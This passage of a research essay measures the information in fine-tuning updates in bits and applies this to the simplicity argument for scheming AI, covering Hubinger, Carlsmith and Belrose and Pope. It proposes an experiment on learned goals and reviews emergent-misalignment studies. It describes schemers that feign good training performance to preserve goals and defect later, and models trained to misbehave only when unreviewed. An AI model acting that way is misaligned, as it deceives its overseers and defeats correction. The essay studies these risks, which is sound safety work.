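The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, not 76. That would reduce the improvement from 15 points to about 3. The results on harder problems are better evidence. Training thirteen numbers on a more difficult set raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from earlier work, so small differences in testing could affect this comparison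 too.

The full program is longer than 26 bytes because the receiver also needs instructions for building the adapter. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the script for an ordinary adapter took 8,376 bits, 40 times as much as the thirteen numbers. A script of that size would bring the total to about a kilobyte. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same adapter to compute compression bounds, and a code this short should make them much tighter. Like other bounds for fine-tuned models, these cover only what the last stage of training added.

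Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it.

### Why reinforcement learning may need less room

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from what the model has to absorb under each method. Supervised training trains the model to reproduce every token of a written solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only outside information it receives is whether each one was correct, which is at most one bit per answer. With four answers to each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the data, the rewards carry at most 90,000 bits. This limit doesn't by itself limit the size of the update, because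 the randomly sampled answers also affect the weights.

Whether a small number of parameters is enough can depend on which ones are trained. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only selected entries of an adapter. When they chose 10,000 entries at random, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B only from 9.5 to 9.8 per cent. Choosing the same number of entries for their consistent gradients raised it to 64.2 per cent, slightly above the 62.8 per cent reached by training the full adapter. In supervised training, the choice of entries usually mattered little.

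They attribute this to the direction of the training steps. Successive supervised steps for this model pointed mostly the same way, so almost any subset of entries made progress. Successive reinforcement steps were nearly at right angles and largely cancelled, except in a few entries.

A count of trained numbers also leaves out the mask that records their positions. For 10,000 entries out of 20 million, the mask takes about 12.4 bits per entry, compared with 16 bits for each value. TinyLoRA needs no mask because its directions are computed from the weights and a seed. It also started from instruction-tuned models, which may make reinforcement learning easier.

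In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights with reinforcement learning for 24 hours on one graphics processor. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed, while rank-256 adapters greatly improved some models and harmed others. Their best model went from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. These results seem to contradict the idea that small adapters suffice, but with so little training time, the small adapters may have failed because they learned too slowly, not because they were too small to hold the solution. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which adapters of minimal rank matched full reinforcement learning.

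### Storing the difference between two models

An existing fine-tuned model can also be described by its difference from the base model. In *BitDelta* (2024), James Liu and colleagues compressed this difference to about one bit per weight. They kept only the sign of each weight's change, plus one scale per matrix, and adjusted the scales so the outputs matched the fine-tuned model's. This shrinks the difference for a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 875 megabytes, with little loss of performance. Later methods allocate bits less evenly. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) gives higher precision to the strongest components of the difference, and *ComPEFT* (2025) drops many changes and quantizes the rest.

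These files are small enough for engineers who want to store many versions of one model, but their sizes are poor estimates of how much information fine-tuning added. At one bit per weight, the difference for SmolLM3 takes 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest dataset takes about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the training would be about 100 times shorter. Their figures therefore imply that one-bit results overstate the information added by fine-tuning, although they write that the results understate it.

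A sparse difference can also take many bits to describe. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of a model's 16-bit weights stay the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. The training program changes nearly every weight in its high-precision copy, but rounding to 16 bits hides any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. These small changes add up over many steps, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed by the end of training. If 5 per cent of 7 billion weights differ in no particular pattern, the list of their positions alone takes about 250 megabytes.

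*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that most of the gain in reasoning lies in the strongest rank-one term of the change to each matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that term takes 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full change. Even so, 8,192 is far more than TinyLoRA uses for a whole model.

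### Selecting an ability or learning one

A 26-byte update can't hold much mathematics. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a gain of 15 points, the larger estimate, means about 200 more correct answers. The update has roughly one bit for each, too few to store the answers, so nearly everything the adapted model uses to solve the problems must already be in the pre-trained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

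Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, argue more broadly that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model could already produce. They compared three base models with four versions trained from them by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, each trained version's most probable next token differed from its base model's at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. Most of these were positions where the base model was uncertain, and the trained version's top token was almost always among the base model's five most probable.

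They then had the base model write solutions but swapped in the trained model's token wherever their choices differed. This was bound to give exactly the trained model's accuracy, because both models always chose their most probable token, so the corrected text was the text the trained model would have written. A more informative test swapped tokens only where the base model was uncertain. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair of models and came close in another. They also trained models without reinforcement learning, adjusting predictions only at uncertain points in a few hundred of the base model's own solutions, and report results as good as those from full reinforcement learning.

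An update that changes few tokens may still need a long description, because choosing the right token at each uncertain point could take a complicated rule. Akgül and colleagues therefore trained adapters to imitate the reinforcement-trained models. Rank-32 adapters, with under 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model, matched the accuracy of the reinforcement-trained models. But 0.3 per cent of 7 billion weights is 21 million numbers, or 42 megabytes at 16 bits, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out a great deal of learning.

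The dispute partly depends on what it means for a model to have an ability already. Language models give almost every string some probability, so every correct proof is among their possible outputs. Picking out a correct proof takes 4 bits if one attempt in 16 is correct, but 200 bits if one in 2²⁰⁰ is, and in the second case most of the credit for the proof belongs to whatever does the picking. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models solved more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions when both had many attempts. This is good evidence that the training selects from what the base model could already do, as long as the number of attempts is modest. Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward also gets no learning signal unless the model sometimes succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that rewards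 for partial progress could solve this problem and teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested the distinction on models whose abilities they had set up. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in a particular way, such as by leaving out obvious risks, but only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Each had a control model that never misbehaved. They then trained both models in each pair on open examples of the behaviour, changing only a random 5 per cent of the parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour took it up more strongly than its control. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters for either model to learn, or so many that both learned easily.

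This supports the idea that bringing out an existing behaviour takes a smaller update than teaching a new one. Since training always stopped after 100 steps, the experiment measures how fast the model learns as well as the size of the update. It also measures a difference between models, so without a control you can't tell from a small update whether a behaviour was already there.

A small update can teach a model a new task if the task is simple. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on converting map directions into left, right, ahead or behind. It failed on all 128 questions, almost always because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. A published patch that changes 130,188 weights largely stopped the repetition and raised accuracy to 22 per cent. A rank-1 adapter trained on worked solutions reached 100 per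 cent, but adapters trained without them did not learn the task.

The patch seems to have removed an obstacle, while the adapter learned a procedure from its examples. The adapters also damaged a related skill, answering questions about distances. The patched model had answered over 90 per cent of these correctly, but the adapters reduced this to 2 per cent or less because they applied a learned solution template to them too. The rank-1 adapter contains roughly 700,000 numbers, more than enough to store a procedure that fits in a few lines of code.

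The base model's pre-training may also have already covered the task. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, and note that Qwen's pre-training may have included similar problems. If so, a short update could be eliciting memorized solutions instead of a general skill. The number of bits would be small in either case, so testing on problems written after the model's training ended is a better way to tell the two apart.

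### Short updates to complex behaviours

The number of bits in an update measures how far a behaviour is from a particular base model, so even a very complex behaviour may need only a short update. Suppose a base model contains a chess engine that takes 10 million bits to describe, but uses it only after a certain code word. An update that makes the model use the engine all the time might take 50 bits. If the model contains no information about a newly invented card game whose rules take 2,000 bits to describe, an update that adds the game needs about 2,000 bits. Chess is then 40 times simpler than the card game by conditional length, but 5,000 times more complex by total length.

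The inequality that connects C(T_δ) to C(T_δ | θ) can't be used to correct the order, because K(θ) is so large. If a model's shortest description takes a billion bits, an update of 208 bits implies only that C(T_δ) is at most about a billion and 208 bits.

Another base model could reverse the order again. If its pre-training text had included the card game but no chess, the card game would need the shorter update. Replacing the base model θ₁ with θ₂ can change a conditional length by up to the number of bits needed to describe one model given the other, which may be billions. Switching between ordinary programming languages changes the length far less.

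The measured differences between base models are large. Besides the tenfold gap between Qwen and Llama, Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance. For Olmo3 7B, post-training cut the program needed for a top score on the same mathematics problems from about 5 million bits to 10,000.

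## The simplicity argument about scheming, in bits

Conditional description length matters to an argument about which goals AI systems acquire in training. Almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, since performing well in training may help it achieve that goal later. A model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all of time might do whatever its trainers reward, so that it gets through training unchanged and can collect coins afterwards. Without scheming, only goals close to the intended one lead to equally good performance. If training favours simple goals, it may therefore find a simpler one among the many that motivate scheming than among the few that produce good performance without it.

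### World model, optimizer and goal

Evan Hubinger (2022) presented a version of this argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes training so demanding that every successful model fully understands what its trainers want. He then divides a model into a world model, an optimizer that works out how to achieve goals, and a goal, so that

L(model) ≈ L(world model) + L(optimizer) + L(goal)

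where L is a length in bits. All successful models need much the same world model and optimizer, so only the last term differs. A model that simply has the intended goal must contain a full description of it. A model that aims at whatever its trainers want needs enough detail to identify the right target. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal there is. Making the intended goal more complicated lengthens the description of the other two models but not the schemer's, so beyond some level of complexity the schemer is the simplest.

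An audience member objected that a schemer must be more complex, because it has to model the training process as well as its own goal. Hubinger replied that scheming takes more computing time but not more weights. The schemer works out what its trainers want each time it runs, using knowledge that the other models also have. He accepted that this slows schemers down, but expected developers to favour models that can compute more, because they generalize better.

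Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), is less sure that schemers differ from other models only in their goals. Reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect might need extra parameters, especially in a network that doesn't clearly separate its goal from everything else. Carlsmith considers this extra reasoning the main argument against schemers among the arguments based on the finished model.

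### Program length and parameter count

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple". One, which Hubinger uses, is the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights carry out. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the programming language can change the length by up to a constant, and Carlsmith doubts that this constant can be ignored here. If two goals differ by 50 bits, a constant of a few hundred bits could reverse which one is simpler.

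The alternative is to count the parameters the network itself uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this measure because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate, though he leaves open how to count them. The two measures can differ enormously, as they did for the one-line rule in DeMoss and colleagues' grokking experiments.

### From a million parameters to 50 bits

Carlsmith starts by estimating how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept from scratch. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves at most a million parameters per concept. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters by not having honesty in its goal.

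The 1 per cent and the 10,000 are guesses, which Carlsmith considers conservative. With 500,000 concepts, roughly the number of words in a large dictionary, each would get only 20,000 parameters. The calculation also gives an average, and honesty could take more parameters than the average concept. If concepts share parameters, dividing the total among them doesn't show how many fewer parameters a network would need without one of those concepts.

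If trainers reward honesty, a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what to imitate. The relevant quantity is therefore the length of the goal given the world model. In the pointer model, which Hubinger has also used, the goal amounts to an instruction to pursue a concept already in the world model. Carlsmith asks why pointing to a complicated concept should take more parameters than pointing to a simple one. The Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi may be harder to represent than pleasure, but a model that has both concepts might need about the same number of extra parameters to pursue either.

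Pointers could still differ in length if the model stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, the intended goal is at position 12,634 and some goal that motivates scheming is among the first 100. Pointing to the intended goal takes 14 bits and pointing to the schemer's goal takes at most 7, not counting the bits that mark where a pointer ends. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, though he doubts that anyone should rely much on the assumption that concepts are stored in a list.

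He limits the possible difference by supposing that the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵). Strings of 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest goal that earns full reward without scheming has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer can save at most 50 parameters.

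This figure depends on the intended goal being a single concept in the world model. If the model had to combine four concepts to express the goal, that could take 200 bits. The schemer's goal might also need extra bits to extend it beyond training. Most importantly, the figure is correct only if scheming adds no machinery. If reasoning about when to defect took 60 extra bits, the schemer would be the more complex model. Sixty bits is very little, since even the 13-number adapter that Morris and colleagues trained contains 208.

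### Negligible or overwhelming

The table shows what these savings mean in a trillion-parameter model at one bit per parameter. The last column gives the ratio of probabilities under a prior of 2^−length.

| Saving | Share of the model's capacity | Advantage under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits (a whole concept) | 1 in a million | 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |
| 50 bits (an average pointer) | 1 in 20 billion | 10¹⁵ |
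| 7 bits (the numbered list) | 1 in 143 billion | 128 |

Carlsmith treats the 50 bits as a share of the model's capacity and concludes that the advantage is probably very small. This fits the argument he finds most convincing for why training would favour simplicity, which is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses and so raises the reward. If doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 0.1, freeing 50 parameters in a trillion would lower it by less than 10⁻¹¹, far too little to influence training.

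Hubinger measures the gap by how much pressure it would take to reverse it. If training favours deceptive models by 10 bits, he thinks a modest remedy, such as combining several models, might be enough. If it favours them by 10,000 bits, developers might have to fundamentally redesign training. He considers the actual number unknown. On this scale, 50 bits is a serious obstacle, because training without a remedy would produce a schemer about 10¹⁵ times as often as the alternative.

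The factor of 10¹⁵ can arise even if no schemer has a shorter goal than the intended one. If all 2⁵⁰ pointers take exactly 50 bits, every goal has the same prior probability. If nearly all of those goals would motivate scheming and only one is the intended goal, schemers as a group are about 10¹⁵ times as probable as a model with the intended goal. Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest model of each kind would show no difference here. Because the probabilities of all goals can't add up to more than one, this is also the largest disadvantage a 50-bit goal can have. If 1,000 goals were acceptable, the disadvantage would shrink about a thousandfold, or by about 10 bits.

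The same prior also makes the advantage fragile. In a two-part code, 50 extra bits spent on the data cancel 50 bits saved on the model. If a schemer's extra reasoning made it predict its training data worse by a total of 50 bits over a trillion tokens, the two models would have the same total description length. The difference in average loss would be too small to detect. Hubinger avoids this problem only by assuming that both models perform equally well.

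### What would decide between the readings

Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training selects among models that fit the data equally well. The prior of 2^−length would be appropriate if training resembled drawing random weights repeatedly until a network fitted the data, and if the share of weight settings that produce a goal halved with each extra bit of the goal's length. For the first condition, Hubinger cites Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that ordinary training produces particular solutions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling.

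A theoretical result called the Levin bound bears on the second condition. As Carlsmith describes it, the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most

2^(−K(f) + c)

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and c doesn't depend on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being very probable, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are. Unless c is known to within a few bits, it also can't settle a difference of 50. Carlsmith suspects that the result may be nearly empty, because the code can be built from the very distribution over weights that it is supposed to explain. He finds the related experiments more interesting, since they measure complexity independently and still find that random weights favour simpler functions. But experiments on small networks with a few binary inputs can't show that the rule holds to within 50 bits for goals in a language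 model.

Other factors could easily outweigh the length of a goal. Under random sampling, one solution is 2⁵⁰ times as likely as another if its region of good weights has 2⁵⁰ times the volume. In a network with a trillion weights, this happens if the region is wider by 3.5 parts in 100 billion in every direction, or by 1 per cent in just 3,500 directions. A slightly more robust way of recognizing faces or correcting rounding errors could have that effect. So even if training does sample in proportion to volume, the 50 bits from counting concepts may be a minor part of the difference between two networks.

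Training could also favour short goals more weakly than the prior does. If each extra bit divided a goal's probability by 2^0.1 instead of 2, a 50-bit difference would favour the shorter goal by 32 to 1. With 2^0.01, the odds would be about 1.4 to 1. Nobody has measured this factor for goals, and Carlsmith says he is not assuming that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

The order in which a network learns things may matter more than any property of the finished model. Hubinger calls this path dependence and found evidence on both sides in 2022. Copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalized very differently after the same further training, which suggests that the path matters, but networks that grok all end up with the exact rule. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence. If the path does matter, a network could learn a goal before its world model contains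 most of the 2⁵⁰ concepts, and the goal's length given the final world model would be a poor predictor of whether the network learns it.

Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favored simplicity and had no path dependence, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, then training on gold coins should produce a schemer whose goal is to maximize hydrogen. He doubts that it would. One could reply that goals prominent in training are easier to point to, but this would also apply to the intended goal and the reward, which are especially prominent. Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a model gains little by protecting a goal that training will keep simplifying.

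### The dispute over counting

One argument for expecting schemers counts possible goals instead of measuring the length of any particular goal. If far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, a schemer seems the more likely result. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks can't generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so specifying one arbitrary set of answers takes about 179 megabytes. Nearly every set that agrees with the 992 examples is wrong on almost all the other problems, yet trained networks do generalize.

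Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly, did no better than chance on new ones, and were often close in weight space to networks that generalized well. Belrose and Pope conclude that ordinary training is nothing like drawing uniformly from all the functions that fit the training data. They blame the assumption of a uniform draw on the principle of indifference. This principle gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any, and it gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

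Hubinger replied that one should count programs instead of functions. Suppose all programs are N bits long and a function needs only L of those bits. The other N − L bits can take any value, so 2^(N−L) programs compute the function. If addition takes 200 bits and a list of the 992 answers takes about 14,200, programs that add outnumber programs that use the list by a factor of about 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, even though the second group includes every possible way of answering the remaining problems. By this count, one should expect generalization, and counting becomes another form of the simplicity argument. One comment on the essay illustrates the connection: "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", but random bits after "is" will nearly always name some other goal.

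This reply answers the overfitting example, but it doesn't show that neural networks follow the same rule. Belrose objected that training adjusts the weights of a circuit of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger said the calculation is easy to adapt to programs of fixed size. However, the share of weight settings that leads to each goal has to be determined empirically, and neither of them had measured it.

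Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument itself, because if "simple" means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then simplicity is only another word for likelihood. Carlsmith gives a similar warning, which applies to the factor of 10¹⁵. A 50-bit difference guarantees that factor only if the code is based on how likely training is to produce each model, and Carlsmith's 50 bits come from counting concepts.

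Belrose and Pope also give a parody argument that overfitting is simple, because an overfit network could give the same answer to every problem outside its training set. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function doesn't seem simple. Counting bits supports his reply, because such a network has to recognize its training problems, and listing 992 random problems out of 100 million takes nearly 18,000 bits. A schemer pursues the same goal throughout, and it needs no such list if it can judge from its general knowledge when defecting would succeed.

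Carlsmith defended a weaker version of the counting argument, which treats the number of possible goals as a reason for concern when nothing better is known. If Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is reasonable to guess that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. That guess shouldn't change much if we learn that Bob once played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Similarly, he argued, the failure of a counting argument about overfitting doesn't make schemers improbable. He thought it more useful to look for evidence that training actively disfavours schemers, which would make them improbable.

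Belrose and Pope believe such evidence exists. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. These points are relevant, but they apply to any capable model that plans ahead or responds to small details, so they don't obviously single out schemers, and training has already overcome much of this bias in any model able to scheme.

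Belrose and Pope's doubts about a separate goal slot are harder to answer. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and expect networks trained for particular tasks to lack a general-purpose optimizer that could take any goal. Such a network may have no goal pointer whose length we could measure. If two networks behave differently, one still has a conditional description length given the other, but that length would include every difference between them, not only what we would call a difference in goals.

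### The measurement the argument needs

To support or refute the simplicity argument, a measurement would have to estimate

L(intended goal | W) − L(schemer's goal | W)

where W is the knowledge and general reasoning ability that the two models share. The second length must include any weights that scheming itself requires. Subtracting the compressed sizes of two whole networks would be too crude, because noise and loose upper bounds could each outweigh a difference of 50 bits.

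The measurement would need to resolve differences of tens of bits, or fewer if the true difference is closer to the 7 bits in Carlsmith's list. It would also need to use a code that reflects what training favours. Otherwise, even an exact difference in length would not give the odds of getting a schemer.

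## Measuring which of two learned goals is simpler

No published study appears to have compared the compressed sizes of two learned goals or reward functions. The test proposed below would be a first attempt, using existing compression methods. It could use harmless goals, since the first step is to find out whether one goal consistently compresses to a smaller size than the other.

### A proposed comparison

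*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the kind of ambiguity the test requires, in which a proxy goal correlates with the intended goal on the training inputs but not on others. For example, an agent in a text game might earn a reward for every coin it picks up. If every coin in training is gold and nothing else is, "collect coins" and "collect gold objects" earn the same reward. The agent's response to a silver coin or a gold ring would show which goal it has.

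The comparison would have five steps:

1. Train two copies of one base model, W, on the same ambiguous games. Add a small set of games with silver coins and gold rings to both runs, but reward one copy for coins there and the other for gold. Keep only pairs that earn equal reward on the ambiguous games.
2. Test both copies on new games with silver coins and gold rings, and score each copy by both reward functions.
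3. Subtract W from each copy's weights and compress the difference until the model's behaviour changes by a fixed amount. Measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions before and after compression. Use a wide set of inputs, with separate limits for ordinary text, ambiguous games and games that tell the goals apart.
4. Count all the bits in each compressed difference, including masks, scales and instructions for the decoder.
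5. Repeat everything with at least 20 random seeds per goal, several tolerances, several base models and several kinds of compression, such as quantization, low-rank factors and retraining in a random subspace.

The second step follows *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which scores agents by a proxy reward as well as the intended one. A low score on the intended reward could just mean that the agent plays badly. If the agent also scores highly on the proxy reward, it can still play and has learned the proxy goal instead.

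The test also needs two controls. Comparing models with the same goal but different random seeds would show how much the size varies by chance. Adding random exceptions to the goals would show how the size responds to a known amount of information. The researchers could pick 100 named objects, decide at random which of them the agent must avoid, and train both goals again with this list added. Any description that preserves the whole list needs about 100 more bits. If the measured size rises by 3,000 bits, the method uses 30 bits for each bit of content.

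### General and narrow misalignment

The closest experiments on language models study emergent misalignment, and they compare weight changes without counting bits. In emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model trained further on narrowly harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on bad medical advice is ambiguous in the same way as the gold coins, because the model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to give bad answers in general.

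In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions, and about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not teach the model to give bad advice only about medicine. It still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At one-twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

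The researchers had to add a penalty to obtain a narrow solution. For each medical example, another language model wrote a parallel one in a different field, such as finance. The training program then penalized the model for diverging from the original chat model's predictions on these parallel examples. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty sometimes only hid the general solution. The model seemed narrow at first but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight change.

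They compared general and narrow solutions in three formats, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Two were low-rank adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. The third was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state.

They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small parameter norm, which is the length of the weight change as a vector. They multiplied each solution's weight change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the general solution's.

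By stability, they mean how well a solution withstands noise. They replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is noise at right angles to x and ε sets its strength. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow, which they found less surprising because the penalty pushes strongly in that direction.

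Each measure corresponds roughly to a number of bits. Under a bell-curve prior centred on zero, a smaller weight change is more probable and so takes fewer bits. A change that tolerates twice as much noise relative to its size needs about one bit less precision per number, which would save about 5,120 bits on a steering vector with 5,120 numbers. The results therefore suggest that the general solution has the shorter code, given the chat model. The proposed test might widen the difference, because compression would also have to preserve the narrow model's good answers outside medicine.

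However, the general solution's predictions diverged from the chat model's about twice as far as the narrow solution's did, even on medical questions. The same absolute tolerance is therefore a smaller share of the general solution's total change, so researchers should also try tolerances proportional to each solution's total change.

### Simplicity or lower loss

The general solution had a lower loss than the other solution, which favored it during training regardless of its length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity.

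In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must first recognize a question as medical, and that rare failures to do so can greatly increase its average loss. Suppose a general model always gives the next word of bad advice a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. A narrow model gives it 0.95 when it recognizes the question, but only 0.01 in the 2 per cent of cases when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.142, although it does better on 98 per cent of the words. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model could treat uncertain cases as medical.

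Another commenter gave an explanation closer to description length. The model that wrote the bad advice had a system prompt asking for subtle misalignment, and a short instruction may be easier to learn than the same instruction with a condition attached. If the condition is "only in medical answers", it might take about 20 bits to encode. The two solutions could then rank in the same order whether they are described by a prompt or by a steering vector, but differ by 20 bits with the prompt and 5,120 bits with the vector.

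One result makes it uncertain even which solution is simpler. Training a rank-1 adapter repeatedly on about four examples also produced a narrow solution, although the model gave bad medical advice much less often. Training on five examples sometimes produced general misalignment. A program that stores the examples and repeats the training would therefore be about the same length for either solution.

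### Rank-1 adapters

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced general misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including rank-1 adapters, but says its cause remains contested. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 numbers and takes about 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. That size is an upper bound on the description length of general misalignment, given the chat model. But narrow solutions fit into the same formats, so counting trained numbers doesn't show which is simpler.

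An update this small probably relies on something the model already represents. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) extracted a direction associated with misalignment from one model's internal state and added it to another model that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that pre-training had prepared both models to respond to the same direction.

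Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment with bad financial advice and again found general misalignment. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it and to protect the model against more bad advice, but these effects largely disappeared when the good and bad answers had similar lengths. The data for the two goals in the proposed test should therefore match in superficial features such as length. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn only in the first phase of training, so it is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

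General misalignment may not be a single goal with a single description length. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that trained models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the base model represented as similar to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

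They also extracted a misalignment direction from each trained model and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one Olmo model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Two models that both count as generally misaligned can therefore contain quite different changes, which might compress to different sizes.

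### Description lengths that predict learning

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether description lengths predict what a network learns, though they studied image features rather than goals. Their networks had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour and a watermark that correlated with the answer. The colour was easy to learn but less reliable than the digit's shape. The watermark could predict the answer better than the shape, but using it required memorizing many patterns.

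In a two-part code for N labels, a feature costs L + N · D bits, where L is the length of its description and D is the average number of bits per label that it leaves. A more complex feature B becomes cheaper than a simple feature A when N exceeds

(L_B − L_A) / (D_A − D_B)

If A takes 500 bits and leaves 0.30 bits per label, while B takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.05, the switch from A to B comes at 18,000 images. Marty and colleagues estimated L by training a network on images in which only one feature predicted the answer, then measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

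This is good evidence that such lengths track which features networks learn, but the method has an advantage because the area measures how quickly a network learns a feature, and the experiment tests which feature a network learns from a given amount of data. The size of a compressed weight difference might predict this less well. The simplicity argument also compares goals that earn equal reward, so D_A equals D_B and there is no switching point. The goal with the shorter description is then favored by L_B − L_A bits, however much data there is.

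Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, compared two image classifiers that behaved alike on ordinary training images, one of which they had trained to do badly on certain other images. They estimated each network's description length from the chance that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around its trained weights where predictions stay almost the same. The classifier that generalized badly had the longer description, even when they used only training images to define the region.

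This resembles the result the proposed test is meant to detect, but which network had the shorter description depended on when they measured. For much of training, it was the network that generalized badly. The order reversed at about step 30,000, when that network began to overfit. The proposed test should therefore compare several checkpoints from each run.

### Unequal excess length

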